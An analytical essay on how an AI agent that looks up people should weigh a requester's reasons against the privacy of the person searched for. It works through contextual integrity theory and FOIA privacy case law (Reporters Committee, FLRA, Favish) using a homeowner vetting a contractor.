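# How an AI Agent Should Balance a Requester's Interest Against Third-Party Privacy

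## What is at stake when an assistant looks someone up

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can pursue a complex goal on its own, with only limited human oversight. Many agents can search the web, read what they find and write it up, so people use them to look up other people. Each request sets the user's reason for asking against the privacy of someone who is not part of the conversation. Officials and judges have dealt with the same conflict for decades, usually when one person asks a government office for a file about another. Companies that build AI systems now have to decide how their products should handle it.

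Suppose a homeowner, before signing a contract to have a kitchen rebuilt, gives an agent the contractor's name and asks whether he has ever been arrested and where he lives. The homeowner has a fair reason to ask, since the contractor will be in the house for weeks, sometimes alone, and will probably want a deposit.

The homeowner is the requester, the person who asks, and the contractor is the subject, the person the information is about. The holder decides whether to hand over the information. Here the holder is the agent, although it draws on earlier holders such as court clerks, newspapers and data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal records).

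The subject has by far the weakest position of these parties, because nobody tells him about the request. He cannot point out that the arrest was of another man with the same name, that prosecutors dropped the charge, or that he keeps his address private because of a violent relative. Nor can he appeal a decision he doesn't know about. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) raises the problem of bystanders affected by an agent they never dealt with, and leaves open whose consent should govern those effects. The homeowner's consent plainly cannot replace the contractor's. Unlike a records clerk, the agent also works for the homeowner.

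### What an agent adds to a search engine

A person using a search engine still has to open the pages it lists, discard the ones about namesakes and work out which pages concern the same person. An agent does this work for the requester, removing the effort that used to shield people whose details were technically public. American lawyers call that protection practical obscurity.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a stranger can learn this way into three tiers. For the contractor, the top tier would hold whatever a keyword search finds, such as a phone number or a business listing. The middle tier holds facts that a page implies without stating. For example, a post complaining about a school closure and the traffic on a particular bridge suggests that the writer has children and lives near the bridge. The bottom tier holds facts that can only be found by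 combining sources. A photograph of the man's van in a driveway, a race result that gives his town and a local planning notice might together reveal his street address.

Combining harmless facts could expose a secret long before computers existed. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest greets him and says he was the first person to confess to the priest. Each remark is harmless alone, but anyone who hears both knows who the murderer is.

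Tools that compile a profile of someone on request have obvious honest uses, as Mireshghallah and Li (2025) acknowledge in *Position*. But they worry that people with no technical skill can now find the details that make stalking, impersonation or doxxing (exposing someone's private details, often to invite harassment) possible. Their table of privacy incidents lists the person who receives such a profile as a malicious user. Chen and colleagues also model the asker as an adversary, though the motives they consider range from harassment to headhunting. Modeling the asker this way is sensible for studying attacks, but it leaves out the harder case, where the asker means no harm and wants the same facts an abuser would want.

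An agent may also collect more than the task needs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, lists this and the unintended inference of especially sensitive facts among the new risks of agents. While checking whether the contractor has been arrested, an agent might come across his divorce file and draw conclusions about his drinking. Only the homeowner sees the agent's answer, so the contractor can't read it and object to a false claim, as he could if a newspaper printed it.

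But an agent can be more discreet than a search engine, if somebody has worked out what discretion requires. A search on the man's name returns whatever ranks highest, including his home address, while an agent can check his license and insurance, report on those, and leave the address out.

### Over-disclosure and over-refusal

An assistant that holds information about someone can err by sharing what it should withhold (over-disclosure) or by withholding what it should share (over-refusal).

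Over-disclosure harms the contractor. He may lose the job because of an arrest that never led to a conviction, or because of someone else's arrest wrongly attributed to him, and never learn why. If the assistant disclosed his home address and he later quarrels with the homeowner about the bill, an angry customer will know where he and his family live, and no correction can undo that.

When an agent refuses too readily, the homeowner suffers first, either hiring the contractor without a check or spending an evening on research the agent could have done in minutes. Other people in the house share the risk of an unchecked hire. The contractor can lose too, if his record is clean and a check would have won him the work. Refusing also doesn't reliably protect him, since the homeowner may be able to buy the same facts from a data broker.

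A user who runs into a needless refusal can complain, rephrase the question or switch to a rival product, but the subject of a needless disclosure usually doesn't know about it. A developer that learned only from its users would therefore hear far more about over-refusal than over-disclosure, and would probably drift toward disclosing more. Bad publicity and regulators push the other way, but only when a disclosure is discovered.

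### Contextual integrity

We need an account of what privacy protects before we can say which disclosures are errors. An agent could assemble everything in the contractor's profile from public pages, so the obvious account, that privacy protects only facts that aren't already public, handles his case badly.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social setting, such as medicine, schooling or commerce. The theory does not presume that sharing information is wrong. A patient loses no privacy by describing symptoms to a doctor, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by passing them to the patient's employer. A full description of a flow specifies five parameters, and omitting any of them makes it ambiguous. The parameters for the two halves of the homeowner's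 request are listed below.

| Parameter | Meaning | The arrest | The home address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on | The agent, drawing on court records and old news | The agent, drawing on a broker's listing or a property record |
| Recipient | Who gets it, and in what role | A customer choosing a tradesman | The same customer |
| Subject | Whom it is about, and in what role | A tradesman, though the record describes him as a suspect | A tradesman, though the record describes him as a resident |
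| Information type | What kind of fact it is | An accusation, perhaps never proved | The place where he and his family live |
| Transmission principle | The terms on which it moves | On request, without his knowledge; before, open to whoever went to the courthouse | On request, without his knowledge; before, given to neighbors, utilities and officials for their own purposes |

Some parts of the request fit the setting better than others. Customers commonly ask about a contractor's reliability and honesty, so some information about criminal conduct arguably fits, though a recent theft conviction fits better than an arrest alone. The home address fits poorly because a customer ordinarily needs a business address and a license number. If the contractor took the deposit and vanished, the homeowner would become a creditor who needs somewhere to send court papers, and the address would fit much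 better. Only the homeowner's role would have changed, and the agent would have to take the homeowner's word for that.

The table also shows the flaw in the argument that "public is public". Nissenbaum applies the comparison to court records, noting that a paper file in a courthouse and an identical copy online differ in who receives them and on what terms.

When a new practice doesn't match established norms, Nissenbaum gives the norms the benefit of the doubt, then tests the practice against the interests of those it affects, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Chen and colleagues use the theory more strictly. In their model, the central violation is a stranger's reuse of a fact that somebody published for a different, limited purpose, which would count against the homeowner almost whatever the reason for asking. Nissenbaum's looser version seems more useful for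 an agent that has to serve honest users, though it leaves a good deal to judgment.

None of the theory's five parameters covers how the recipient will use the information, and that gap matters here. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding such a parameter, and Nissenbaum reports being "increasingly persuaded". For now, the theory can account for purpose only indirectly, through the recipient's role or the terms of transmission. Agents raise a further difficulty because they are too new for settled norms to have formed around them. Jenkins and colleagues held a workshop with thirty experts in March 2026 and report disagreement over whether to adapt the theory to agents or replace it.

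### The Freedom of Information Act

Contextual integrity helps to describe a request. For worked answers, the richest source is probably an American statute about government files. The Freedom of Information Act, or FOIA, is section 552 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. It lets "any person" ask a federal agency for its records. The requester must describe the records reasonably and follow the agency's published procedure, and need not give a reason. (Reasons do affect the price and the queue: commercial users can face higher fees, and a requester who shows a compelling need can get a faster answer.)

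The agency that holds the records decides whether to release them, and has twenty working days to tell the requester its decision and the reasons for it. A requester who is refused can appeal to the head of the agency and then sue in a federal district court. The judge reviews the matter afresh and may read the disputed records in private, and the agency bears the burden of justifying its refusal. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest if it can reasonably be separated.

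The section gives all of those notices and appeals to the requester and nothing equivalent to the subject, even though the privacy interest belongs to the individual and not to the agency, as the Department of Justice explains in its guide to the case law. The agency therefore argues on behalf of someone who may not know about the dispute. An AI agent with the contractor's details is in a similar position, except that no judge is involved.

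Two of FOIA's nine exemptions protect personal privacy. Exemption 6 covers "personnel and medical files and similar files" whose disclosure "would constitute a clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". Exemption 7(C) covers records that an agency compiled for law enforcement, where disclosure "could reasonably be expected to constitute an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". "Would" requires more certainty than "could reasonably be expected to", and only Exemption 6 includes the word "clearly". According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 7(C)* chapter, the omission of "clearly" makes it easier for an agency to justify withholding law enforcement records, because those records are inherently more invasive.

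"Unwarranted" is what turns these phrases into a balancing test, a procedure that weighs the subject's privacy against the interest in disclosure. The Justice Department's guide sets out four steps for Exemption 6:

1. Decide whether the information is in a personnel, medical or similar file. Courts read "similar" broadly enough to take in nearly anything that applies to a particular person.
2. Decide whether disclosure would threaten a substantial privacy interest. If it would not, Exemption 6 gives no ground for withholding.
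3. Identify the public interest in disclosure, which under FOIA means the interest in learning what the government is doing. If there is none, the agency withholds.
4. Weigh the two only if both are present.

Many requests therefore never reach the balancing test. For those that do, the guide quotes the federal appeals court in Washington as saying that the presumption in favor of disclosure is as strong under Exemption 6 as anywhere in the Act.

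The homeowner could in principle ask the government half of the question. According to the Department of Justice's reference guide for requesters, if someone asks whether another living person has ever been the subject of a criminal investigation, the department will almost always "neither confirm nor deny" that it has such records unless that person consents. It makes exceptions where disclosure would invade no privacy interest, or where a strong public interest outweighs the privacy interest. The department has to give the same response about people with no file, because if it answered freely about them and refused only about the rest, every refusal would reveal that a file exists. Likewise, if an agent reported clean records but declined to discuss the others, its refusal to discuss the contractor would reveal that the contractor had a record.

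FOIA applies only to the federal executive branch, so it does not govern the agent, or the courts, local police forces and private companies that would supply most of the contractor's profile. Its case law is still useful because for decades judges have had to apply the same few words to new facts and explain the results in writing. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 6* page shows the range of issues, including home addresses, lists of names, promises of confidentiality, the rank of an official accused of misconduct, facts already in the public domain, and disclosures that would benefit the subject. Most of these have some counterpart in requests to an assistant.

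The case law is lopsided, though, because the Act empowers a court to order the release of records that an agency wrongly withheld. The typical lawsuit therefore comes from a requester who was denied records, and judges have often examined claims that an agency withheld too much. Excessive disclosure mostly reaches them by other routes, if the person the records describe finds out about it at all.

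### Rules, standards and model specifications

An AI developer that wants to draw on this reasoning would naturally put it in a model specification. This is the developer's published statement of how its AI models should behave, which it uses in training and evaluation. The specification's drafters must choose between a rule and a standard for each kind of request.

A rule fixes the outcome in advance for cases with certain facts, as in "do not give a private individual's home address to another private individual". A standard names what matters and leaves the decision to whoever faces the case, as in "do not give out an address where that would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy". FOIA's "clearly unwarranted" test is a standard, while its twenty-day deadline is a rule, since anyone can check whether an agency has met it by counting the days.

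The rule about addresses would be easy to apply and test, and it would treat every contractor alike. But it would also require the model to refuse a homeowner whose deposit has disappeared. Under the standard, the model could distinguish that homeowner from someone who is merely curious, provided that it judges well and the user tells the truth. However, an outsider would find it much harder to check whether the model had followed the standard. Vague words are workable in FOIA partly because an agency that misreads them may have to defend itself before a judge, whose written reasons then guide other agencies. A model applying the same words answers within seconds, usually with no reviewer and no written reasons to guide later decisions.

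## A compiled criminal record: the Reporters Committee case of 1989

FOIA's phrase "unwarranted invasion of personal privacy" is a standard, but in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) the U.S. Supreme Court turned it into something close to a rule for compiled criminal records. According to the Justice Department's current guide, the case still governs every privacy decision under the Act.

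The record in dispute was a rap sheet, the FBI's summary of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. The FBI had compiled rap sheets on more than 24 million people from information sent by local, state and federal police, and it normally kept each one until the subject turned 80. Some were incomplete or wrong, or contained entries about other people with similar names.

In 1978 Robert Schakne, a CBS reporter, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the rap sheets of four brothers who ran a company called Medico Industries. A state crime commission had described the company as a legitimate business dominated by organized crime figures. The company had also allegedly won defense contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman. The FBI refused at first, then released what it had on three of the brothers after they died,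 which left only the request about Charles Medico, who was still alive.

The requesters wanted only the entries on Medico's rap sheet that were already public record, and they stressed that bribery, embezzlement or other financial crimes would be of special public interest. The Justice Department replied that it had no record of financial crimes by him and refused to confirm or deny that it had any record of other crimes. When the case reached the Supreme Court, it therefore concerned only nonfinancial offenses, which may never have happened.

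The trial court sided with the department. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed, holding that a person's privacy interest in facts already on the public record was minimal at best. It also doubted that federal judges should make "idiosyncratic" assessments of which disclosures served the public, so it deferred to the disclosure policies of the states and towns where the records originated. Those seeking a rehearing then pointed out that most states refuse to give criminal-history summaries to the public. The appeals court stopped relying on state policy but still ruled against the department. It told the trial judge to consider only whether Medico's privacy interest had faded because the entries were public at their source.

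Judge Kenneth Starr had joined the original ruling but now dissented. He noted that federal agencies also hold birth certificates, divorce decrees and mortgage records that are public somewhere. He wrote that the majority's approach would make the government a clearinghouse "releasing records on any person, to any requester, for any purpose". The Supreme Court reversed in March 1989. All nine justices agreed that the rap sheet should stay closed, and Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for seven of them.

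### Public entries in a private compilation

The requesters argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in events that were already public. Stevens rejected this as a "cramped notion of personal privacy". Nearly every fact about a person is known to someone else, so if one disclosure ended privacy, little would be left to protect. He treated privacy as a person's control over information about himself, and concluded that a collected rap sheet differs from scattered entries. A stranger might find the entries after "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations", but the FBI had them in one computerized summary. Medico stood to lose what Stevens, borrowing a phrase from the government's side, called the "practical obscurity" of his record.

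Stevens showed that legislators drew the same distinction. Members of the public could get a summary of someone's criminal history in a state only in Florida, Wisconsin and Oklahoma. The other 47 states restricted these summaries, even though the individual events were public. Congress had opened rap sheets to banks, the securities and nuclear industries, and some licensing officials, but not to everyone. Largely out of worry about computer data banks, it had also passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits what federal agencies may disclose from their files on individuals.

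A rap sheet may reveal nothing beyond what courthouse files already state, unlike the two remarks in Gavison's story about the priest, which reveal something new when combined. Stevens was concerned that someone could easily find all the information in one place, and that a computer could preserve for decades what people would otherwise have forgotten.

One of Stevens's arguments is weaker than the rest. He reasoned that if the summaries were freely available, nobody would need FOIA to get them. But that is true of almost any record people request, so taken literally, the argument would make almost every requested record obscure. The News Media & The Law's *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), a retrospective from the losing side, complains that later courts have reasoned in nearly this way. In one of its examples, a federal appeals court refused to give a man documents he had obtained under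 FOIA years earlier. The comparison between searching many courthouses and getting a single printout supports Stevens's conclusion without this argument.

### What counts as public interest

Having found a substantial privacy interest, Stevens weighed against it only the public interest in FOIA's basic purpose, which he took to be letting citizens know "what their government is up to". Information about private citizens in government files does not serve that purpose if it "reveals little or nothing about an agency's own conduct".

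Under this definition, the journalists had no public interest to weigh against privacy. Stevens wrote that any past convictions would not make Medico's alleged dealings with the congressman better or worse, and would not show how the Defense Department awarded its contracts. The journalists could have asked the Defense Department for the contract records, or for any procedures it had for checking whether a contractor's officers had criminal records. Stevens accepted that there is some public interest in anyone's criminal history, but said it was not the kind that FOIA exists to serve.

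This seems a little hasty. If the Pentagon had given contracts to a company whose officer had a string of convictions, the public would have learned something about how carefully it checked its contractors, although the rap sheet alone would not show what officials knew. The requesters went too far the other way. The U.S. Department of Justice objected in its reply brief that they treated any information about a government contractor's background as easily outweighing his privacy.

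The News Media & The Law reports a broader complaint from open-government advocates, that arrests and convictions are themselves government actions. An arrest that never leads to a prosecution helps to show how officials decide which cases to drop, and arrests without convictions may reveal something about who ends up behind bars. That is true, but both examples concern patterns across many cases, which a researcher can usually study without names.

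The Supreme Court had already dealt with a request of that sort in *Department of the Air Force v. Rose* (1976). Student law review editors researching discipline at the military academies asked the Air Force Academy for summaries of hearings in which panels of cadets judged other cadets accused of lying, stealing or cheating. They wanted copies without names or other identifying details. The Academy refused, although it posted the summaries on 40 bulletin boards for its own cadets, with all names removed except those of guilty cadets who had left.

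The U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order for the Academy to give the summaries to a judge, who would read them in private and help delete whatever identified a cadet. If the deletions could not protect the cadets, the summaries would stay closed. But the Academy could not withhold them merely because someone might still recognize a former classmate, since Exemption 6 protects only against "clearly unwarranted" invasions of privacy.

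The editors could learn how the Academy disciplined its cadets without learning who the cadets were. But a rap sheet without Medico's name would have been useless to Schakne, and removing names wouldn't work for a homeowner who wants to know about one particular contractor. Stevens also cited *Rose* to support practical obscurity. He argued that if a cadet keeps a privacy interest in a punishment that was once posted on a bulletin board but since forgotten, an ordinary citizen must have a similar interest in an old arrest.

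### Why the requester's reason does not matter

Schakne was investigating possible corruption, one of the best reasons a requester could have, but Stevens gave it no weight. Whether an invasion of privacy is warranted, he wrote, "cannot turn on the purposes for which the request for information is made". The journalists had the same rights as anyone else, so if the FBI had to tell them about Medico, it would also have to tell a neighbor, a prospective employer, landlord or lender, or anyone who simply wanted to confirm a suspicion. The main exception is for people who ask for records about themselves, since an agency has no reason to protect them from their own request.

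This rule ignores the requester's purpose, for at least two reasons. First, an agency has little control over where a document goes after releasing it. In its 2004 guide, the Justice Department therefore tells agencies to consider what any other requester or eventual recipient might do with the information, as well as the person asking. Second, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg explained in a later case, the rule stops officials and judges from favoring requesters they find worthy.

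The worry about later recipients is weaker for an AI agent, because an agent answers one user and nobody else sees the answer unless that user passes it on. But the agent usually has to take the user's word, so if a story about a stolen deposit is enough to get the contractor's address, anyone willing to tell that story can get it.

The rule also seems less harsh in law than it would in an agent. In some statutes, Congress had opened rap sheets to banks and licensing officials because it judged their reasons good enough. FOIA could ignore purpose partly because other laws accounted for it. If a developer copied only the FOIA rule, a user with an excellent reason would have no other way to get the record from the agent.

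Starr had wanted judges to consider both how a requester would use a rap sheet and who its subject was, so that a high official would get less protection than an anonymous neighbor. Stevens rejected any inquiry into use, but he did take the subject's identity into account by limiting his holding to records about private citizens.

### One balance for every rap sheet

Stevens went beyond Medico's case and settled the question "as a categorical matter". If someone asks for the police records of another private person, and the request seeks no official information about an agency, releasing them is always an unwarranted invasion of privacy. For such rap sheets, the privacy interest is always high and the public interest, in FOIA's sense, is at its lowest. Weighing the interests case by case would produce the same answer every time, with more work and more room for error.

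The main obstacle to treating rap sheets as a class was what the Court itself had said in 1978. It had let a federal labor agency withhold witness statements as a class, under a different exemption, without proving that each release would do harm. But it had added that Exemption 7(C), which refers to "an" unwarranted invasion, seemed to require a showing in each case. Stevens replied that one can ask whether releasing rap sheets would invade privacy in general as well as in a single case. He also relied on Congress's 1986 change from "would" to "could reasonably be expected to", which he thought fitted a judgment about types of record.

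This part of the ruling stunned even the government's lawyers, according to The News Media & The Law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the decision a "strikingly broad victory". Lower courts have since disagreed about how far the categorical approach extends, as the Department of Justice acknowledges in its guide to Exemption 7(C).

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed that Medico's rap sheet should stay closed but preferred a flexible balance to the categorical rule. He imagined a rap sheet showing that a candidate for Congress had been convicted of tax fraud five years earlier. Releasing it could hardly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, he argued, because the candidate gave up any interest in hiding the conviction by running for office.

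The majority could answer that a candidate is not a private citizen in the relevant sense, so the categorical rule would not cover him. But the example is a stronger objection to Stevens's definition of public interest. The candidate holds no office yet, and his conviction reveals nothing about how any agency behaves, so the voters' obvious interest in it would seem not to count. If he keeps even a small privacy interest, the record stays closed. The Justice Department maintained in its 2004 guide that candidates do keep some privacy rights.

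### Home addresses and the text of the Act

Five years later, in *United States Department of Defense v. FLRA* (1994), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to people with no criminal history. Two local unions had asked federal agencies for the names and home addresses of the employees they represented. The agencies gave the names and work stations but withheld the home addresses. A federal labor law requires agencies to give unions the information they need for bargaining, "to the extent not prohibited by law". The Privacy Act prohibited releasing the addresses unless FOIA required it, so the Court had to decide whether Exemption 6 applied.

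The unions had a strong claim by ordinary standards. Congress had declared collective bargaining to be in the public interest, and the federal labor authority had found the addresses necessary for it, because employees can give a union's message fuller attention at home. The Court gave these points no weight. The addresses would reveal almost nothing about how the agencies did their work, so the Court called the relevant public interest "negligible, at best". It therefore didn't need to settle how strong the privacy interest in a home address is, which lower courts had rated anywhere from "minuscule" to "important". It found the interest more than trivial, even though many addresses were in telephone directories, because many people don't want work matters or unsolicited mail to follow them home. It also noted that the unions could ask employees for their addresses at work. In practice, the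 unions wanted the addresses of nonmembers who had chosen not to share them.

Ginsburg agreed with the result only because she felt bound by the 1989 decision. Her separate opinion makes what is still the main objection to that decision, which is that the "core purpose" limit appears nowhere in FOIA. A requester doesn't have to show that a request serves any public purpose, and Exemption 6 refers only to a "clearly unwarranted" invasion, without specifying what can warrant one. Before 1989, courts could count an interest such as collective bargaining. She thought they could do so again without judging the merits of individual requesters, because Congress had endorsed this purpose and chosen the employees' union to pursue it.

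The majority declined what it called an "ambitious invitation to rewrite the statutes". Congress could have made an exception to the Privacy Act for unions but had not, and it could still correct the result.

Ginsburg's reading of the text seems better, but the argument for the limit is practical. If every kind of public benefit counts, a judge has to compare the value of a union's mailing list with that of a news story or a safe choice of tenant, and the Act doesn't explain how. The News Media & The Law reports that John Daly, who worked on the 1989 case for the government, has said the limit came from this need for a standard.

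Congress gave the critics some support in 1996, when it amended FOIA and declared in its findings that the Act gives people access to records for any public or private purpose. But the same finding made that access subject to the exemptions, and Congress did not change the wording of either privacy exemption. The finding supports a right to request records for any reason, which nobody had disputed, more clearly than it supports counting that reason when weighing disclosure against privacy. Courts have kept the 1989 definition, and the Justice Department's 2004 guide still presented it as the governing rule.

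### The Justice Department's procedure

Soon after the ruling, the department turned it into instructions for the officials who answer requests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 6 and Exemption 7(C)* (1989) amounts to a short algorithm, which officials apply once a record is of a type that one of the two exemptions covers:

1. Would disclosure threaten the privacy of an identifiable, living person? If not, the privacy exemptions do not apply. If so, go to step 2.
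2. Would disclosure to the general public serve any public interest? Consider the content and context of the information, and ignore the requester's circumstances and plans. If there is no such interest, withhold. If there is, go to step 3.
3. Would disclosure shed light on how an agency performs its statutory duties? If not, withhold. If so, go to step 4.
4. Compare the size of the two interests. If the privacy interest is greater, withhold. If the public interest is greater, the privacy exemptions do not apply.

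Step 3 was new in 1989. Officials were also to consider whether deleting names would be enough to protect people, and whether the record belonged to a category they could withhold without further weighing.

The strength of the privacy interest doesn't matter until step 4. At steps 2 and 3, even a slight privacy interest prevails because there is no public interest in disclosure to weigh against it. As the appeals court in Washington said in a case about retired federal employees, "something, even a modest privacy interest, outweighs nothing every time". The Justice Department's current guide softens this slightly by requiring a substantial privacy interest.

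Suppose the homeowner sends the FBI a request for the contractor's rap sheet. The contractor is alive and identifiable, and a criminal record is plainly personal, so the request passes to step 2. The homeowner's own plan to hire him is irrelevant there, but other customers might benefit from knowing about a dishonest tradesman, so an official could find some public interest. At step 3 the request fails. The rap sheet would reveal nothing about how the FBI or any other agency does its job, and the official withholds it without asking whether it shows a burglary conviction from last year or a dropped charge from 1985. (In practice the official could use the categorical rule and skip the exercise.)

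Like the unions' request, a request for the contractor's home address from another federal file would fail at the same step, even if the contractor had disappeared with the deposit and the homeowner needed the address to sue him. The outcome would change only if the homeowner asked for different information. For example, if the contractor had renovated housing on an Army base, a request about how the Army vets its builders would reach step 4, though the Army could probably answer much of it without naming him.

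The algorithm would be easy for a model to follow and would give consistent answers, but step 3 is a poor fit because most of what people ask an assistant about other people has nothing to do with government. Someone trying to find an old classmate before a reunion would get the same refusal as a stalker, because neither request sheds light on an agency. This definition of public interest makes sense for a law about government files, where a refused requester is still free to look elsewhere. An assistant would need a different test for which interests count.

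### Practical obscurity when an agent does the searching

Stevens pictured a searcher going from courthouse to courthouse. By 2004 Utah's Judicial Council, considering whether to put court records online, conceded that practical obscurity might prove to be "nothing more than a quaint, Luddite notion". The council still thought the idea helped balance public access against privacy, but it recommended online access anyway. In 2009 The News Media & The Law also found the notion almost quaint, but it quoted Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute: "We do have privacy because we have practical obscurity." Where courts have put their records online, an agent can now do much of Stevens's diligent search in minutes.

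As agents make public records easier to find, those records might lose their protection, since the 1989 procedure protects public information only while it is practically obscure. An agent could then justify reporting the contractor's old arrest by saying that the homeowner could easily have found it anyway. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the arrest would be easy to find only because of agents.

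Stevens's own reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. Computers were already making records easier to compile in 1989, and he treated that as a reason to take the privacy interest more seriously. Several of his grounds don't depend on how hard a search is, including a person's control over information about himself and the decision of 47 states to restrict summaries of public events. On this reading, a full criminal record needs more justification than any single entry in it, however easy the record is to compile. An agent could therefore look for recent judgments over the contractor's work without searching the court records of every county he has lived in since he was 18.

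One agent's refusal would protect the contractor less than the FBI's refusal protected Medico. The FBI held the compiled record, so its refusal left Schakne to search courthouse records. No single agent controls access to the contractor's record in that way, so it stays obscure only if other agents and data brokers also refuse or the homeowner decides the search isn't worth the trouble.

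## Death-scene photographs: what a requester must show after Favish

Under the 1989 procedure, most requests for records about a private person fail because the records would reveal nothing about how an agency works. Allan Favish, however, requested police photographs of a dead man because he suspected that federal investigators had reached the wrong conclusion about the death, and FOIA exists to let citizens check on investigators. In *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), the Supreme Court had to decide how much a requester must show before such a suspicion can weigh in favor of disclosure.

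The dead man was Vincent Foster, President Clinton's deputy White House counsel, who died of a gunshot wound in a Virginia park in 1993. The park is federal land, so the U.S. Park Police took the photographs. Five inquiries concluded that Foster had killed himself, but conspiracy theories still circulated. Favish, a lawyer who openly doubted the official finding, sued for the photographs. The federal appeals court in Washington had already upheld the government's refusal to release them, but courts in California sided with Favish. The Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rules for "Survivor Privacy" in Favish* (2004) recounts that all nine justices then ruled against him, in an opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy.

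Foster's relatives joined the appeal and submitted a sworn statement opposing release. This is rare because the subjects of a request seldom know about it. The Department of Justice points to an executive order that sets up a system for notifying businesses when someone asks for their information, but the order does not cover individuals.

### The relatives' own privacy

Favish argued that the exemption protects only people whose personal details are in the record. In 1989 the Court had described privacy as a person's control over information about himself, and the photographs contained no information about Foster's family. Foster himself was dead, and the 1989 procedure protected only the living.

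Kennedy replied that privacy covers more than control over information about oneself. The relatives had an interest in "their own peace of mind and tranquility", which publishing the pictures would damage even if it did not affect Foster's reputation. He pointed to the common law and to a long tradition of letting families control images of their dead, and reasoned that Congress wrote Exemption 7(C) in 1974 against the background of this tradition. The relatives' interest was no weaker because Foster had been a senior official, because other pictures from the scene were already public, or because ten years had passed.

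The Department of Justice concluded that being a public figure should not reduce a person's privacy under FOIA at all. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from a case about an official's relatives. Courts still treat officials' own privacy as somewhat reduced, as the department's current guide acknowledges. They have also moved away from the department's 2004 view that a person's own privacy rights end at death. The department now reports rulings that death only weakens those rights, including a 2014 ruling that defendants who died without a conviction keep an interest in their reputations.

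An agent could easily overlook people in the relatives' position, because the user's question doesn't mention them. Someone who asks for pictures of a fatal car crash names only the driver. The contractor's home address is also the address of everyone who lives with him, even though they aren't offering contracting services.

### Evidence that something might have gone wrong

Kennedy held that once a privacy interest is at stake, the requester must show that the public interest is significant and more specific than wanting the information for its own sake, and that the information is likely to advance that interest. Whether officials bungled or covered up the investigation of a death is clearly a significant question. But the photographs would help answer it only if officials had failed in some way that the photographs could reveal, and Favish had to give the Court a reason to think they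 had.

The Ninth Circuit had accepted evidence and argument that would justify Favish's doubts "if believed". Kennedy objected that this forced judges to take even incredible allegations at face value. The exemption would become "nothing more than a rule of pleading", which anyone could defeat by writing the right accusation. He required evidence that "would warrant a belief by a reasonable person" that the alleged misconduct might have occurred. Until the requester produces it, courts have nothing to weigh against privacy. This requirement rests on a presumption that officials acted properly, which the requester's evidence has to overcome. Favish had produced none, and the Ninth Circuit's *Favish v. National Archives & Records Administration* (2004) ended the case that May with a short order to enter judgment for the government.

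Read literally, the threshold is fairly low, because "might have occurred" requires much less than "probably occurred". But the Department of Justice, which had just won the case, called the standard "not easily met", and courts have generally applied it that way. In a 2017 case the department cites, a military institute had trained thousands of foreign students over four years, and allegations of two errors were not enough to justify identifying the students and instructors.

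The threshold applies only to requesters who allege negligence or wrongdoing. Several trial courts have said that someone who wants to understand an agency's policy doesn't have to meet it. Oddly, this means a requester with a half-formed suspicion may do better not to mention it and to ask how the agency usually handles such cases.

### Testing the interest but not the motive

Requesters usually don't have to explain their requests, but Kennedy accepted that they must when they rely on alleged misconduct to overcome another person's privacy. This is compatible with the 1989 decision because the court examines the public interest that the requester asserts, not the requester's motive. Suppose a tabloid editor had wanted the Foster photographs only to sell newspapers, but had a sworn statement from an officer who saw colleagues move the body. The editor would have had a better case than Favish,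 however sincere Favish was.

This distinction can be hard to maintain in practice. The Department of Justice cites a 2011 trial court opinion saying that the public interest "depends on how the requester plans to use the records", which is close to a test of the requester's purpose. The phrase can be read more narrowly, as referring to what the public could learn from the records, but an official who asks a requester about planned use will probably hear about both.

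### One release and one answer

Kennedy also had a practical reason for demanding evidence first. In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge can issue a protective order that lets one side see a sensitive document but forbids passing it on. FOIA has no such mechanism, so the Court could not let Favish use the photographs to test his theory and then return them. Once the government releases a record to one person, it belongs to everyone. As an earlier appeals court put it, Congress gave "the scholar and the scoundrel equal rights of access". The Court therefore had to consider what all the media might do with pictures of Foster's body.

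This premise is weaker for an agent, which answers one user at a time and can examine a record and report only the conclusion, an option FOIA does not offer. Suppose the homeowner suspects that the license number on the contractor's estimate belongs to somebody else. The agent could compare the name and address on the license record with those on the estimate, and say whether they match without repeating the address.

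But the agent has no protective order either. It can ask the homeowner to keep an answer private, but nothing happens if the homeowner posts it online. A developer also faces a version of Kennedy's problem when it decides how a model should respond to a certain kind of story. Although each answer is private, the model will respond in much the same way to everyone who tells that story, whether their motives are good or bad.

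### Using released names to find out more

Favish thought the photographs themselves would prove something, whereas the names at issue in the Supreme Court case *United States Department of State v. Ray* (1991) would have been only a starting point for further investigation. In 1981 the United States began intercepting boats of Haitians trying to reach Florida without permission. It sent most of the passengers back, after Haiti's government promised not to prosecute them for leaving. To check whether Haiti was keeping that promise, State Department staff interviewed a sample of those who had returned and assured them of confidentiality. By March 1985 they had spoken to 812 people, nearly 23 percent of those intercepted, and only two had mentioned a threat or mistreatment.

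Michael Ray, a Florida lawyer, represented Haitians who were seeking asylum because they feared persecution if they went home. The government used interviews with returnees to argue that the fear was unfounded. Ray asked for the reports of those interviews and received 25 documents, 17 of them with the names removed. He wanted the names so he could find the returnees and interview them again.

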